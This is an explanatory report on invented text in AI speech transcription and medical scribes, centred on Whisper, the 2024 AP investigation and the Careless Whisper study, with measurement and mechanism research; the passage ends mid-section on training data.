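# Fabricated text in AI speech transcription of medical and official records

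## What do speech-to-text tools and AI scribes do, and what counts as fabricated text?

Speech-to-text software uses a model called a speech recogniser to turn recorded speech into writing. People have long used such models for captions, voice commands and dictated letters. Since about 2023, hospitals and family doctors have also adopted AI scribes, which record a whole conversation, transcribe it, and draft the note or letter for the patient's file.

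Speech-to-text tools and AI scribes sometimes get words wrong, such as the name of a drug. Now and then they also produce a fluent sentence that nobody spoke. Such a sentence is fabricated text, meaning words in a transcript or note that nothing in the recording supports. Researchers usually call this hallucination.

### From recording to record

*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) describes how a large American hospital network uses Abridge, a widely sold AI scribe. The doctor starts a recording on a phone or laptop and talks with the patient as usual. A speech recogniser converts the audio into a transcript, which is meant to reproduce the conversation word for word. A large language model, a program that generates text, then drafts a much shorter note from the transcript under the usual medical headings: history of the complaint, physical examination,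 assessment and plan. The doctor reads the draft, makes any changes she wants, and signs it. This sign-off makes her responsible for the text. The signed note goes into the electronic health record, where the next doctor will find it. The record does not include the audio or transcript, which the network keeps for only 30 days.

Both the speech recogniser and the language model that writes the note can invent text, but the recogniser's inventions are harder to catch. Suppose the recogniser puts the words "No allergies" into the transcript during a pause, while the doctor is typing. The phrase looks like every other line of the conversation, so the language model will include it in the note as something the patient said. Abridge lets the doctor highlight any part of the note and see the transcript passage behind it, but here the transcript would contain the same error. To catch it, the doctor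 would have to listen to the audio or remember that the patient never said it.

The other source of fabricated text is the note-writing model, which can add a sentence that is not in the transcript, such as a normal heart examination that never took place. The transcript is still sound, so comparing the note with it reveals the addition. Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *AI in NHS care* cites a press report from December 2025 of a consultation in which the recording stopped halfway and the software "simply made up the second half". Because there was no audio left to transcribe, the note-writing model is the more likely source. This single anecdote does not show how often this happens.

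*Beyond human ears*, a 2025 review of the risks of AI scribes, distinguishes standalone applications, which require the clinician to transfer the text into the record by hand, from scribes built into the record system. Products also differ in whether they process the conversation live or after it ends.

### Why clinicians want them

An AI scribe does a different task from the dictation software doctors have used for decades. A doctor who dictates composes each sentence and knows what should appear on the screen, while a scribe has to work out from a loose conversation what belongs in the note. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a 2026 review, points out that an AI scribe can therefore drop details, attribute a remark to the wrong person or fabricate content, and cautions against applying evidence from older speech recognition directly to every new product.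 An AI scribe is more like a human scribe, an assistant who writes the note while the doctor talks to the patient, though a human who may have misheard something can ask about it. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, notes that hospitals have used human scribes with some success to reduce burnout.

AI scribes appeal to doctors because they promise to reduce paperwork. American doctors do much of it at home in the evening, which they call "pajama time", according to KFF Health News. A study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic institutions, of whom 21% adopted a scribe. HealthDay's *AI scribe use modestly reduces clinical documentation time* (2026) reports that adoption was associated with 16.0 fewer minutes of documentation and 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system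 overall per eight hours of scheduled patient time. The 32% of users who used the scribe for more than half of their visits cut their documentation time by three times as much, RheumNow reports. Time in the record system outside working hours did not change significantly, so the study does not show that scribes reduce evening work.

Other estimates range from smaller to much larger. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a 2026 simulation study, documentation fell from 36.3% of the encounter to 11.2%. Real clinics have not matched that reduction. For *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, 2026), observers timed 169 consultations by nine clinicians in Singapore. Documentation fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient, and consultations got no shorter, but doctors spent 77% of the time in eye contact with the patient,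 up from 70%. Aslim and colleagues estimate that access to Abridge raised physicians' monthly billed work by about 20%. These results need not conflict, because billed work and documentation time are different measures. The time savings alone make a modest case for scribes, and the case is stronger if attention to the patient also counts. The randomised comparison of two scribes that Cheng summarises found some improvement in burnout, along with clinically significant inaccuracies.

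Clinicians have adopted the tools quickly. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 28% of US physicians reported using AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. About 40% of British GPs say they have used an AI scribe, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences*. *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* reports that the share of outpatient consultations using a scribe in one Spanish health system rose from 2.7% to about 31% in sixteen months.

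Doctors' own notes also contain errors, and Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) concludes that it is still unclear whether scribes produce more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians.

### Mistranscription, omission and fabrication

Suppose the patient says: "No chest pain, but I get breathless on the stairs." A transcript can go wrong in at least these ways.

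| Error | What the transcript contains |
|---|---|
| Mistranscription | No chest pain, but I get restless on the stairs. |
| Omission | No chest pain. |
| Fabricated text | No chest pain, but I get breathless on the stairs. My father had a heart attack. |

A mistranscription replaces a spoken word with a different one, usually one that sounds similar, so a reader who notices an odd phrase such as "restless on the stairs" can often guess the original. An omission leaves out something that somebody said. Fabricated text, such as the father's heart attack, has no counterpart in the audio. *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) makes the same distinction and defines hallucinations as fluent, coherent output "entirely disconnected from the input". Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) adopt that definition in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation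 Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* but acknowledge that the field has not agreed on one.

In real output, a single error can fit more than one category in the table. In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 20 speech recognisers and had people judge samples of the errors. One model turned "hungry action hippos fruit" into "Humm reaction in hippos fruit?", which is garbled but clearly based on the sounds. Another turned "ripped ocean jumper" into "Thank you." The judges counted only the "Thank you" as a hallucination. It is also an omission, because the words actually spoken are missing.

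A note is meant to condense the visit, so leaving out a remark about the weather is not an error. Abridge's note-writing model also draws on earlier visit notes and existing diagnoses, so a note can correctly mention diabetes on a day when nobody brought it up. An auditor who compares notes with recordings has to decide how to count such a mention, which has no support in that day's recording but does have a source that a reader can look up.

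These labels don't measure harm. *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "there is some extra bleeding" transcribed as "there isn't some extra bleeding". This one-word mistranscription could easily do more damage than an invented pleasantry.

### Word error rate, and what it hides

Developers mostly compare speech recognisers by word error rate. They align the machine's transcript with a correct one and count the differences:

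**Word error rate = (S + D + I) / N**

Here S is the number of words substituted, D the number deleted, I the number inserted, and N the number actually spoken. A lower figure is better. It can exceed 100% because a recogniser can insert any number of words.

The patient with the sore knee might say these 20 words: "My daughter Siobhan Keogh drove me here because my knee still hurts when I walk down the stairs at home."

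One recogniser gets everything right except the daughter's name, which it writes as "Shivaun Kehoe". Its two substitutions give a word error rate of (2 + 0 + 0) / 20, or 10%. Another spells the name correctly but adds the words "No allergies." at the end. Its two insertions give (0 + 0 + 2) / 20, which is also 10%. The word error rate is the same even though the misspelling would do little harm and the invented words could lead a later doctor to prescribe a drug that the patient cannot safely take.

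Invented text is even harder to detect from the word error rate of a long conversation, because the rate averages errors over more words. Aslim and colleagues report a word error rate of 12.7% for Abridge's recogniser on the company's own benchmark of medical conversations, compared with 16.6% for Google's medical recogniser and 17.1% for Amazon's. In a 1,500-word consultation, 12.7% means about 190 wrong, missing or added words. An invented six-word sentence would change the rate by only 0.4 of a percentage point, which a buyer comparing products would not notice.

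Word error rate can also overstate a recogniser's mistakes. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), who introduced OpenAI's recogniser Whisper in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, complained that the measure penalises harmless differences of style. On several datasets, the rate fell by up to half once they had standardised things like the spacing of contractions.

Ellis and colleagues compared word error rate with medical judgement. Two clinicians compared 298 things patients had said with their faulty machine transcriptions, and rated whether each error would have had no, minimal or significant clinical impact on their understanding of the patient's condition. Word error rate matched their ratings poorly. Scores that compare meaning did somewhat better, but none was reliable. The sample is small and the clinicians agreed on only 79% of cases before discussing them,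 so the exact size of the mismatch is uncertain. The study also covers transcription errors in general, not fabrication specifically.

Word error rate can't be calculated for silence, because the formula divides by N, the number of words in the correct transcript, which is zero. The correct transcript of any non-speech audio (silence, room noise, music) is empty, so *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) counts any text as hallucinated. For recordings that contain speech, Atwany and colleagues propose a separate hallucination error rate, which is the number of samples with a hallucination divided by the number of samples tested. They found that a system with a low word error rate can still produce dangerous hallucinations, and that one with a high rate can produce very few. If a vendor publishes only its word error rate, readers can't tell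 from it how often the tool fabricates text.

### Whisper

Much of the research on fabricated text concerns Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022. Radford and colleagues trained it on 680,000 hours of audio collected from the internet along with its existing transcripts. Engineers call this weak supervision. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) explains that the transcripts aren't guaranteed to be accurate, and that the developers rely on the quantity and variety of the data to make up for it. This approach has largely worked. Whisper handles accents, background noise and unfamiliar subjects well, and it needs no extra training for each new task.

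Whisper also spread for practical reasons. OpenAI published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can download Whisper and run it on their own computer without sending a recording to an outside company. According to OpenAI's *Whisper* page on the code-sharing site GitHub, the code and weights are under the MIT licence, which permits free commercial use. The smallest version needs about one gigabyte of graphics memory and the largest about ten.

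Whisper is no longer the most accurate open speech recogniser. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) cites an average word error rate of 8.1% for Nvidia's Canary-1B-v2, against 9.9% for Whisper large-v3. But that comparison covers 25 languages, nearly all of them European, and Whisper handles 99. SeamlessM4T is also accurate, but its licence rules out commercial products. Whisper large-v3 still gets about 4.6 million downloads a month, roughly eight times as many as its nearest open competitor. Developers also train newer recognisers on Whisper's transcripts, so those recognisers may inherit its faults. Zolkepli judges that Whisper transcribes speech extremely well but produces text even when there is nothing to transcribe.

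Some scribes do not use Whisper. Abridge has its own recogniser, so a fabrication rate measured on Whisper cannot be applied to Abridge without a separate test. *Whisper large-v3-turbo*, a faster version of OpenAI's Whisper, had 7.8 million downloads in a single month of 2026. In its model card, OpenAI warns that the output may include text "not actually spoken in the audio input" and recommends against using the model in high-risk domains such as decision-making, where inaccuracy can lead to seriously flawed outcomes.

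## What did the 2024 reporting and research find?

Hospitals used Whisper even though OpenAI advised against using it in high-risk domains. Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported in an Associated Press investigation, *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, that tens of thousands of clinicians were using a scribe built on it. The article's one measured rate of fabricated text came from *Careless Whisper* (2024), an academic study by Koenecke, Choi and colleagues presented that June.

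Hilke Schellmann of New York University co-wrote both the article and the study, and the Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that funds journalism, supported both. ABC News's version of the article discloses the shared funding but credits the study to Allison Koenecke and Mona Sloane without mentioning that Schellmann co-wrote it. The article is therefore not independent confirmation of the study. Outsiders can still check the study because its authors published the transcripts and the labels they gave them.

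### The Associated Press investigation

Garance Burke and Schellmann interviewed more than a dozen engineers, developers and academic researchers about Whisper adding sentences to transcripts. Some of the additions contained racial commentary, violence or imaginary medical treatments. When a speaker mentioned "two other girls and one lady", Whisper added "um, which were Black". When another speaker said hesitantly that a boy was going to take an umbrella, Whisper added a reference to a "terror knife" and the claim that he "killed a number of people". In a third transcript, Whisper added a nonexistent drug called "hyperactivated antibiotics".

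Burke and Schellmann list the imaginary drug with examples from the study, which used research interviews, not medical consultations. Such an error would be serious in a patient's file, but nothing in the article shows that this one occurred there.

Nabla, a company with offices in France and the United States, sells hospitals an AI scribe based on Whisper. Over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using it, including the Mankato Clinic in Minnesota and Children's Hospital Los Angeles. Nabla estimated the tool had transcribed 7 million medical visits. Two days after the article appeared, Nabla (2024) gave higher figures in its reply: more than 45,000 clinicians, over 85 organisations and 9 million encounters in 24 months. Other vendors used Whisper too. Healthcare IT News' *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say* names Hint Health, which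 had added OpenAI's transcription service to its app so that doctors could record and transcribe consultations.

Burke and Schellmann cite OpenAI's warning against such uses. A spokesperson told them that OpenAI continually studies how to reduce hallucinations, appreciates the researchers' findings and uses feedback when it updates its models. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI that February over concerns about its direction, said the problem "seems solvable if the company is willing to prioritize it".

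The article documents no injured patient and gives no example of an invented sentence in a real patient's note. Burke and Schellmann acknowledge that it is hard to know how the transcripts affect patients, because consultations are confidential, and Nabla deletes its recordings by default. They established that Whisper invents text and that many clinicians use a tool derived from it, but not whether that tool put invented text into medical records, or how often.

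### Interview claims and measured rates

Three of the people interviewed gave figures far higher than the study's.

| Who counted | What they examined | How much contained fabricated text | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A University of Michigan researcher | Transcripts of public meetings | 8 of every 10 he inspected | Interview |
| A machine learning engineer | Over 100 hours of transcriptions | About half | Interview |
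| A developer | 26,000 transcripts | Nearly all | Interview |
| Koenecke and colleagues | 13,140 short clips | 187 clips, or 1.4% | Published method and manual review |

The article does not include the three interviewees' definitions of a hallucination, the lengths of their recordings or the settings they used. The Michigan researcher was also describing transcripts from before he tried to improve the model. The interviewees' figures are anecdotes from experienced users and cannot establish a general hallucination rate for Whisper.

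The interviewees' figures may still be compatible with the study, because Koenecke and colleagues counted clips that lasted about ten seconds on average, while at least two of the interviewees counted whole transcripts. If Whisper invents text in 1% of ten-second clips, independently of the other clips, then a 15-minute consultation, which contains 90 such clips, has a 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%, chance of at least one invention. For an hour-long meeting, the chance is about 97%.

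Real errors probably cluster, and Whisper may behave differently on a continuous recording, so 60% is not an estimate for real consultations. But an engineer who reports invented text in most of his long transcripts may not be exaggerating.

The article warned that the study's rate would mean tens of thousands of faulty transcriptions over millions of recordings. That estimate also depends on the length of the recordings. It is correct if each lasts about ten seconds, but the number would be much larger if the same rate held throughout full consultations.

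The interviewees also said they had never seen another transcription tool hallucinate as much as Whisper. Fortune ran the story under the headline *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*. The interviewees based that comparison on their working experience. The study also tested rival products, but its method makes the comparison hard to interpret.

### Which recogniser does Nabla use?

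As with Abridge, a rate measured on Whisper need not hold for Nabla. In *How we built the best speech-to-text engine for medical encounters* (2023), Nabla's engineers compared commercial recognisers with Whisper on sentences that contained medical terms. Microsoft's Azure got 21.9% of the English terms wrong and Whisper 26.7%. They then fine-tuned Whisper, training the existing model further on their own English and French recordings, and its error rate for English medical terms fell to 19.6%.

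The finished product used both recognisers. Microsoft's Azure produced the live text, shown in grey on the doctor's screen, and Nabla's version of Whisper then corrected it in a second pass, with the corrections in white. The system could choose between the two transcripts, and Nabla could limit its own model to passages where it detected a medical term. So even in 2023, some of the words in a Nabla transcript may have come from Microsoft.

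After the investigation, Nabla wrote that its model was "based on Whisper" but contained many improvements to suppress hallucinations. It had spent three years and $5 million on the work and had trained the model on 7,000 hours of annotated medical conversations. In a second post two days later, Nabla (2024) described Whisper as only a baseline for training its own model. By December, Nabla's *Raising the bar for AI-powered clinical documentation* (2024) referred simply to "proprietary speech-to-text". On one of the company's internal benchmarks, this recogniser had a word error rate of 11.8%, against 16.7% for Whisper large-v3. Fine-tuning evidently made it better at transcribing medical conversation, but word error rate doesn't measure how often it invents a sentence.

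Nabla does not name the underlying model on several other pages. On its help page, it mentions only "a HIPAA-compliant speech-to-text system", a reference to American privacy law for health data. On its trust page, it lists Azure as the supplier for "Speech to Text Operations". This could mean that Microsoft's recogniser transcribes the visits, or that Nabla's own recogniser runs on Microsoft's servers. When it launched a dictation app for Apple computers in July 2026, Nabla (2026) said that it had converted years of its own speech models to run on the device, but did not say what they derive from. A descendant of Whisper may still transcribe the visits, but none of these statements confirms it.

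The recogniser can also change without action by the hospital. Nabla's *Changelog & Upgrades* (2026), which is written for software developers, states that improvements to the company's internal AI models may reach every version of its service. An audit of the product therefore applies only to the recogniser in use on the day of the audit.

Nabla's main defence in 2024 was that the transcript never goes directly into the patient's record, because a second system extracts the relevant information from it. The company splits each draft note into single facts and has a language model check every fact against the transcript and the patient's existing data. It accepts only those with "definitive proof". This is a sensible check on the model that writes the note, but it would not catch a sentence that the speech recogniser invented, because that sentence is already in the transcript.

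The company added that nearly 10,000 physicians had given it feedback and had never reported hallucination as a significant issue. This is some evidence that obvious nonsense seldom reached them, but weak evidence that plausible fabrications were rare, because doctors can report only the ones they notice.

Nabla has since had its output audited every week. *IRM Requirements* (2026), in which another company, MedOne Systems, summarizes Nabla's November 2025 documentation, gives an average of 5% "risk findings". That figure combines hallucinations with omissions, incorrect information, speakers mistaken for one another and text in the wrong section, so it is not a rate for fabricated text alone.

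### How the study looked for invented text

Koenecke and colleagues took their recordings from AphasiaBank, a research collection overseen by Carnegie Mellon University. Aphasia is a language disorder, often caused by a stroke, that makes it harder for people to express themselves in speech. The collection contains interviews with people who have aphasia and a control group without it. Interviewers give both groups similar tasks, such as talking about their lives, retelling a fairy tale like Cinderella, or describing a series of pictures.

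This material suits a test of Whisper because it comes with human transcripts and because OpenAI is unlikely to have trained Whisper on the recordings, since the licence allows only research use.

The researchers used almost 40 hours of English speech from 437 people. They cut it into 13,140 clips of roughly one sentence each, 5,335 from speakers with aphasia and 7,805 from the control group. They then sent the clips to OpenAI's API, an online service that lets other companies' software use Whisper. They set the language to English and otherwise kept the default settings, which should have made the output as predictable as possible.

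Listening to every clip for invented words would have taken a very long time, so the researchers looked for a faster method. They had noticed that Whisper usually transcribed the spoken words in much the same way each time, while the invented words changed. In one clip, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper's April 2023 transcript got this slightly wrong and then added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." Its May transcript of the same clip included an instruction to "dip them both in the mixed egg wash and coat".

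The researchers transcribed every clip with Whisper twice, in April and in May. A program then flagged the clips whose two transcripts differed by more than one token (a word or piece of a word) and for which Whisper had written more than the human transcriber. People reviewed the flagged clips and confirmed fabricated text in 187 of them.

These 187 clips are 1.4% of the total, which the researchers round to "roughly 1%" in the paper's abstract. They transcribed each clip twice and found fabricated text in 312 transcripts, so 125 clips had fabricated text in both transcripts and 62 in only one. The 312 transcripts are 1.2% of all 26,280, which is the better figure for someone who transcribes a recording once.

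### What Whisper added

Koenecke and colleagues judged that the fabricated text in 38% of the 312 transcripts fit at least one of three categories of potential harm.

| Category | Share of the 312 transcripts | What it includes | Example of added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetuation of violence | 19% | Physical violence or death, sexual innuendo, stereotypes about groups | "That was pretty, extremely barbaric." |
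| Inaccurate associations | 13% | Made-up names, places, relationships or states of health | "That's my daughter." |
| False authority | 8% | Language of YouTubers or newsreaders, thanks to viewers, links to websites | "Thank you for watching!" |

The remaining 62% were mostly confusing. Whisper often repeated text, such as a description of Cinderella's dress. According to the paper, such repetition can leave the original meaning intact.

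The 38% measures potential harm. The researchers read the invented text and judged what it could do to a speaker or a reader, but they did not track how any transcript was used. They worry, for example, that a violent sentence in the transcript of a prison phone call could count against the prisoner, or that an invented list of drugs could enter a patient's notes. Both harms are plausible. Other items in the categories seem less dangerous in a medical setting, because a doctor who finds "Thank you for watching!" in a draft will delete it.

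Inaccurate associations are probably the most worrying category for patient records. They appear in about 41 transcripts, or 0.15% of all those produced, and include invented names, relatives and illnesses. They are also harder to notice. When one speaker recalled telling his wife that there was nothing wrong with him, Whisper added "you got quite a handicap", which reads like part of the same anecdote.

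The proportions might be quite different in a clinic, because a patient describing a cough speaks differently from someone retelling Cinderella or describing pictures of a rescue. Koenecke and colleagues expect that a broader set of topics could widen the range of fabrications.

### Aphasia and pauses

Whisper invented text in 92 of the clips from speakers with aphasia (1.7%) and in 95 of the clips from control speakers, who had no speech disorder (1.2%). A gap this large would be unlikely if there were no real difference between the groups (p = 0.019). Koenecke and colleagues also compared 6,046 clips from speakers matched on characteristics such as age, gender, race and education, and found a similar gap, 1.82% against 1.16%. The statistical test appears to treat all clips as independent, although each person contributed about 30 of them, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than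 the p-value suggests.

The researchers suspected that pauses were responsible. They used a voice activity detector, a separate program that marks which parts of a recording contain speech, to measure how much of each clip was silence or background noise. The average was 41% for clips from speakers with aphasia and 15% for control clips.

But the clips with fabricated text contained only slightly more non-speech audio than the others, 29% compared with 26%. Part of this difference arises because a larger share of the faulty clips came from people with aphasia, who pause more. Within the aphasia group the figures were 42.4% and 40.6%, and within the control group they were 16.2% and 15.4%.

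The paper also reports a logistic regression, a method that estimates how much each factor changes the odds of an outcome when the other factors stay the same. The coefficient for the silent share of a clip was 0.951. To see what this means for the two groups, take a clip whose silent share rises from the control average of 15% to the aphasia average of 41%:

**Change in odds = e^(0.951 × (0.41 − 0.15)) ≈ 1.28**

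The odds of invented text become about 1.28 times as high, which would raise a rate of 1.2% to about 1.5%. The estimate is also imprecise, since its standard error of 0.438 gives a 95% range from 1.02 (almost no effect) to 1.60.

Longer pauses may not explain much of the gap between the groups. In the same regression, each additional spoken word raised the odds of invented text by about 6%. People with aphasia said fewer words per clip (12 on average, compared with 16), which multiplies their odds by about 0.80. Their longer silences multiply the odds by 1.28, so the two effects almost cancel out (1.28 × 0.80 ≈ 1.02). Most of the gap is associated with aphasia itself, whose coefficient of 0.368 means odds 1.44 times as high. That coefficient is also uncertain, and is significant only at the lenient 10% level.

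A further comparison in the paper's appendix points the same way. The researchers matched 2,352 clips on silent share and speaking speed as well as on the speakers' characteristics. If pauses caused the gap, it should have shrunk, but speakers with aphasia still had significantly more inventions. (The paper prints the rates as 0.02% and 0.006%. It must mean 2% and 0.6%, since 0.02% of so few clips would be less than one clip.)

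In this smaller sample, the proportion of silence no longer had a detectable effect, but the length of the silence in seconds remained significant in every version of the analysis that included it, so a long pause may matter more than a high proportion of silence.

On this evidence, pauses probably contribute to fabricated text, but other features of aphasic speech, perhaps broken-off words or unusual phrasing, may contribute too. The study did not add or remove pauses, so it can't separate their effect from that of the other features. Experiments on how the model responds to silence can test the effect of pauses more directly.

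### What the count leaves out

The 1.4% is probably too low for the recordings and Whisper version the researchers tested. Their method relied on differences between the two runs, so it missed any fabricated sentence that was identical in both. A stock phrase such as "Thank you for watching!" seems especially likely to recur.

Koenecke and colleagues also selected only transcripts longer than the human version, so a clip would not have qualified if Whisper had replaced a long sentence with a short invented one. They left out text in other languages, which Whisper sometimes produced despite the English setting, because they lacked the resources to determine which passages were genuine. In one control clip, Whisper wrote repetitive Chinese text that ended with thanks for watching. They acknowledge that their total is likely an undercount.

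Whisper had improved by December 2023, when the researchers ran the 187 faulty clips again. It fabricated text for only 12 of them, nine from speakers with aphasia and three from the control group. Chance can't explain such a drop, because Whisper had fabricated text for two-thirds of these clips in both earlier runs. The researchers attribute the drop to changes OpenAI made in late November, which fits the company's later statement that it works on the problem through updates.

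It is less clear how far the overall rate fell. A model can stop failing on some clips and start failing on others, so the researchers also transcribed a random sample of 250 clips from the full set. They found one new fabrication, in which Whisper had a speaker ask why friends would pair them up to see a "Dorothy Maxwell". One case in 250 is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to about 2%, which includes the original 1.4%. OpenAI has since released newer speech recognisers, including one that its developer documentation now lists as gpt-transcribe. The 2023 figures are evidence about Whisper as it was then, and about any copies from that time still in use.

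### Did other recognisers invent text too?

Koenecke and colleagues ran the same 187 clips through rival services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI and found no comparable fabrications. They concluded that the problem was, at the time, "an OpenAI-specific concern".

The test was harder on Whisper than on its rivals because the researchers had chosen clips on which Whisper failed, and another recogniser might fail on different ones. A rival that invented text in 1.4% of clips, as Whisper did, but whose failures were unrelated to Whisper's, would have about a 7% chance of transcribing all 187 without inventing anything, so one perfect score is modest evidence in a product's favour.

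Five companies had perfect scores, so it is unlikely that all of their services were as prone to inventing text as Whisper. Their results are even more impressive if some clips are difficult for every recogniser, perhaps because of long pauses. But the test can't show how often any of them invents text. Measuring that would require checking each service's output on all 13,140 clips or on a random sample.

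The same problem affects the test that Nabla published four days after the investigation. Nabla ran its own recogniser on the 187 clips, had different reviewers check the output in three passes, and reported no hallucinations. This gives some support to the company's claim that its training had removed the particular faults in the study. But Whisper had failed on only 12 of these clips by the previous December, so they were no longer a demanding test. The clips also contain fairy tales and descriptions of pictures, while Nabla's customers record medical visits.

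*Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same five researchers, avoids this kind of selection. It compared Whisper with the five rivals on 6,185 AphasiaBank clips that the researchers had not chosen for Whisper's failures. They had collected the transcripts in October 2023, before OpenAI's November changes. All six services had word error rates 6 to 10 percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia than for the control group. Rev AI had the lowest rates, 12% for speakers with aphasia and 6% for the control group, and Microsoft had the highest, 17% and 9%.

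Whisper's rivals also performed worse for people with aphasia than for other speakers, whether or not they invented sentences. Mei and colleagues recommend that auditors report a hallucination rate as well as a word error rate. They are particularly concerned about AI scribes, because people with aphasia often have trouble writing and typing as well as speaking, and may depend on speech recognition more than other patients do.

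## Why does a speech recogniser write sentences when nobody is speaking?

Whisper writes a transcript one piece at a time, much as a chatbot writes a reply, except that a recording guides its choice of words. When the recording contains no speech, the patterns Whisper learned in training and the text it has already written still make some words more likely than others to come next. It leaves the transcript blank only if stopping is the most likely option.

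### Choosing the next piece of text

Whisper can't process a whole consultation at once. It works on windows of 30 seconds, so the software cuts up long recordings and pads short ones with silence. The first half of the model, the encoder, turns each window into numbers that summarise the sound at each moment. The second half, the decoder, then writes the text. At every step it gives each token, or piece of text, in its vocabulary a probability:

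**p(next piece | audio, text so far)**

The vertical bar means "given". One of the options is a marker that ends the transcript. To write nothing, the decoder has to choose that marker first.

The invented numbers below show how the first choice might look for two recordings, one of a patient who says "My knee hurts" and one of silence.

| First piece | Patient says "My knee hurts" | Silence |
|---|---|---|
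| My | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Thank | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| So | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Stop | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| Anything else | 0.01 | 0.20 |

In its simplest setting, Whisper always picks the most probable piece of text. When the speech is clear, that is "My" by a wide margin. No option stands out during silence, but "Thank" is slightly more probable than stopping, so Whisper writes it.

The next choices are much easier, because the text so far now contains a word. After "Thank", the probability of "you" might be 0.97. Then "for" might get 0.60, "watching" 0.93 and the end marker 0.95. The probability of the whole sentence is the product of the five steps:

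**0.34 × 0.97 × 0.60 × 0.93 × 0.95 ≈ 0.17**

A blank transcript had a probability of 0.28, so it was the better answer even by the model's own numbers. The decoder missed it because it committed itself to the first word before considering where the sentence would lead. (Whisper can also run a beam search, which keeps several candidate transcripts going and compares them.)

The example also shows why the decoder can assign high confidence to text it invented. Only the first step was a close choice, and the later words followed almost automatically. Whisper's built-in filter discards a window when the decoder rates it as probably free of speech and also has low average confidence in the words it wrote. Aparin and colleagues point out that fabricated text often passes both tests. The filter has no independent evidence, since the same decoder supplies both the text and the estimate of whether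 anyone spoke.

The decoder makes the same choice at the end of every spoken sentence. In the examples that Koenecke and colleagues give, Whisper usually transcribes the speaker almost perfectly and then adds words that nobody said.

### Experiments on the mechanism

OpenAI gives a similar explanation in Whisper's model card, where it hypothesises that the model mixes predicting the next word with transcribing the audio. Researchers have since tested parts of this hypothesis.

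Reid (2023), in *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, gave the smallest version of Whisper only padding as audio and supplied the first word of the transcript. The model's most probable next words were those that commonly follow the supplied word. This is close to a direct demonstration of the toy example, although this version has only 39 million parameters, compared with about 1.5 billion in the largest.

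In a clip from a chat show, Reid replaced half a second of the encoder's output with the output for padding. Whisper dropped the words "hot questions" and transcribed the rest of the sentence as before. A short gap within clear speech may therefore lead to an omission rather than invented text, perhaps because the next spoken words quickly guide the decoder again.

A speech recogniser's bias towards likely text can also make it replace words that somebody did say. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) generated 700 synthetic recordings in which one word was unexpected but sounded like a more natural one, such as "white lice" instead of "white rice". In 153 of them (22%), Whisper wrote a word that fitted the context better than the sound. The researchers traced part of this bias to the encoder, which processes the audio, so it does not come only from the decoder,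 which produces the text.

Glazer and colleagues also checked whether the decoder's internal numbers differ between speech and other sounds. They used 400 speech clips and 400 non-speech clips, concentrating on sounds that Whisper had turned into coherent words. A simple classifier given the numbers from the decoder's middle layers told the two groups apart every time. The two groups came mostly from different collections, so the classifier may have picked up other differences between them. Still, the result suggests that Whisper can write sentences for non-speech sounds even when its decoder contains the information needed to distinguish them from speech.

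In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) switched off parts of the decoder. Each of its layers has 20 attention heads, which use the text so far to help choose the next piece. With all of them working, Whisper large-v3 wrote something for 99.97% of 8,732 short recordings of city noise. Switching off three of the 20 heads reduced this to 24.10%, which is good evidence that the decoder's handling of text causes much of the problem. The heads' effects don't simply add up, however, because switching off two of the three together worked less well than switching off the worst one alone. Whisper also transcribed real speech less accurately without the three heads.

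The study of speakers with aphasia could observe the effect of pauses only as a correlation. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested it experimentally in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* by inserting silence at a random point in recordings of people reading sentences aloud. The silence lasted a quarter, a half or three quarters as long as the original recording. Whisper's word error rate rose almost in proportion to the length of the silence. In the smallest of the three Whisper versions tested, well over half of the added words were repetitions.

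The effect varied by accent. With the longest silences, the word error rate of Whisper large-v3 rose from 7.7% to 30.4% for speakers with accents from England, but fell from 19.2% to 14.5% for speakers with Indian accents. Whisper had already added many words to the unaltered Indian-accented recordings, and Ginjala and colleagues think the silence disrupted whatever was causing this. They also found that Whisper transcribed one of the original spoken sentences, "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", as the more ordinary "perhaps we should just go and see what happens".

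### What captions teach the model

The experiments show that the decoder can continue a text without support from the audio, but not why it would begin with "Thank you for watching" rather than some other phrase. The usual explanation for the choice of phrase is the training data.

Radford and colleagues cut Whisper's web audio into 30-second segments and paired each with the matching part of the transcript. They inspected the sources on which an early version of Whisper did badly and found many transcripts that were incomplete or out of sync with the audio. They removed poor sources, but are unlikely to have caught every bad pair in such a large collection.

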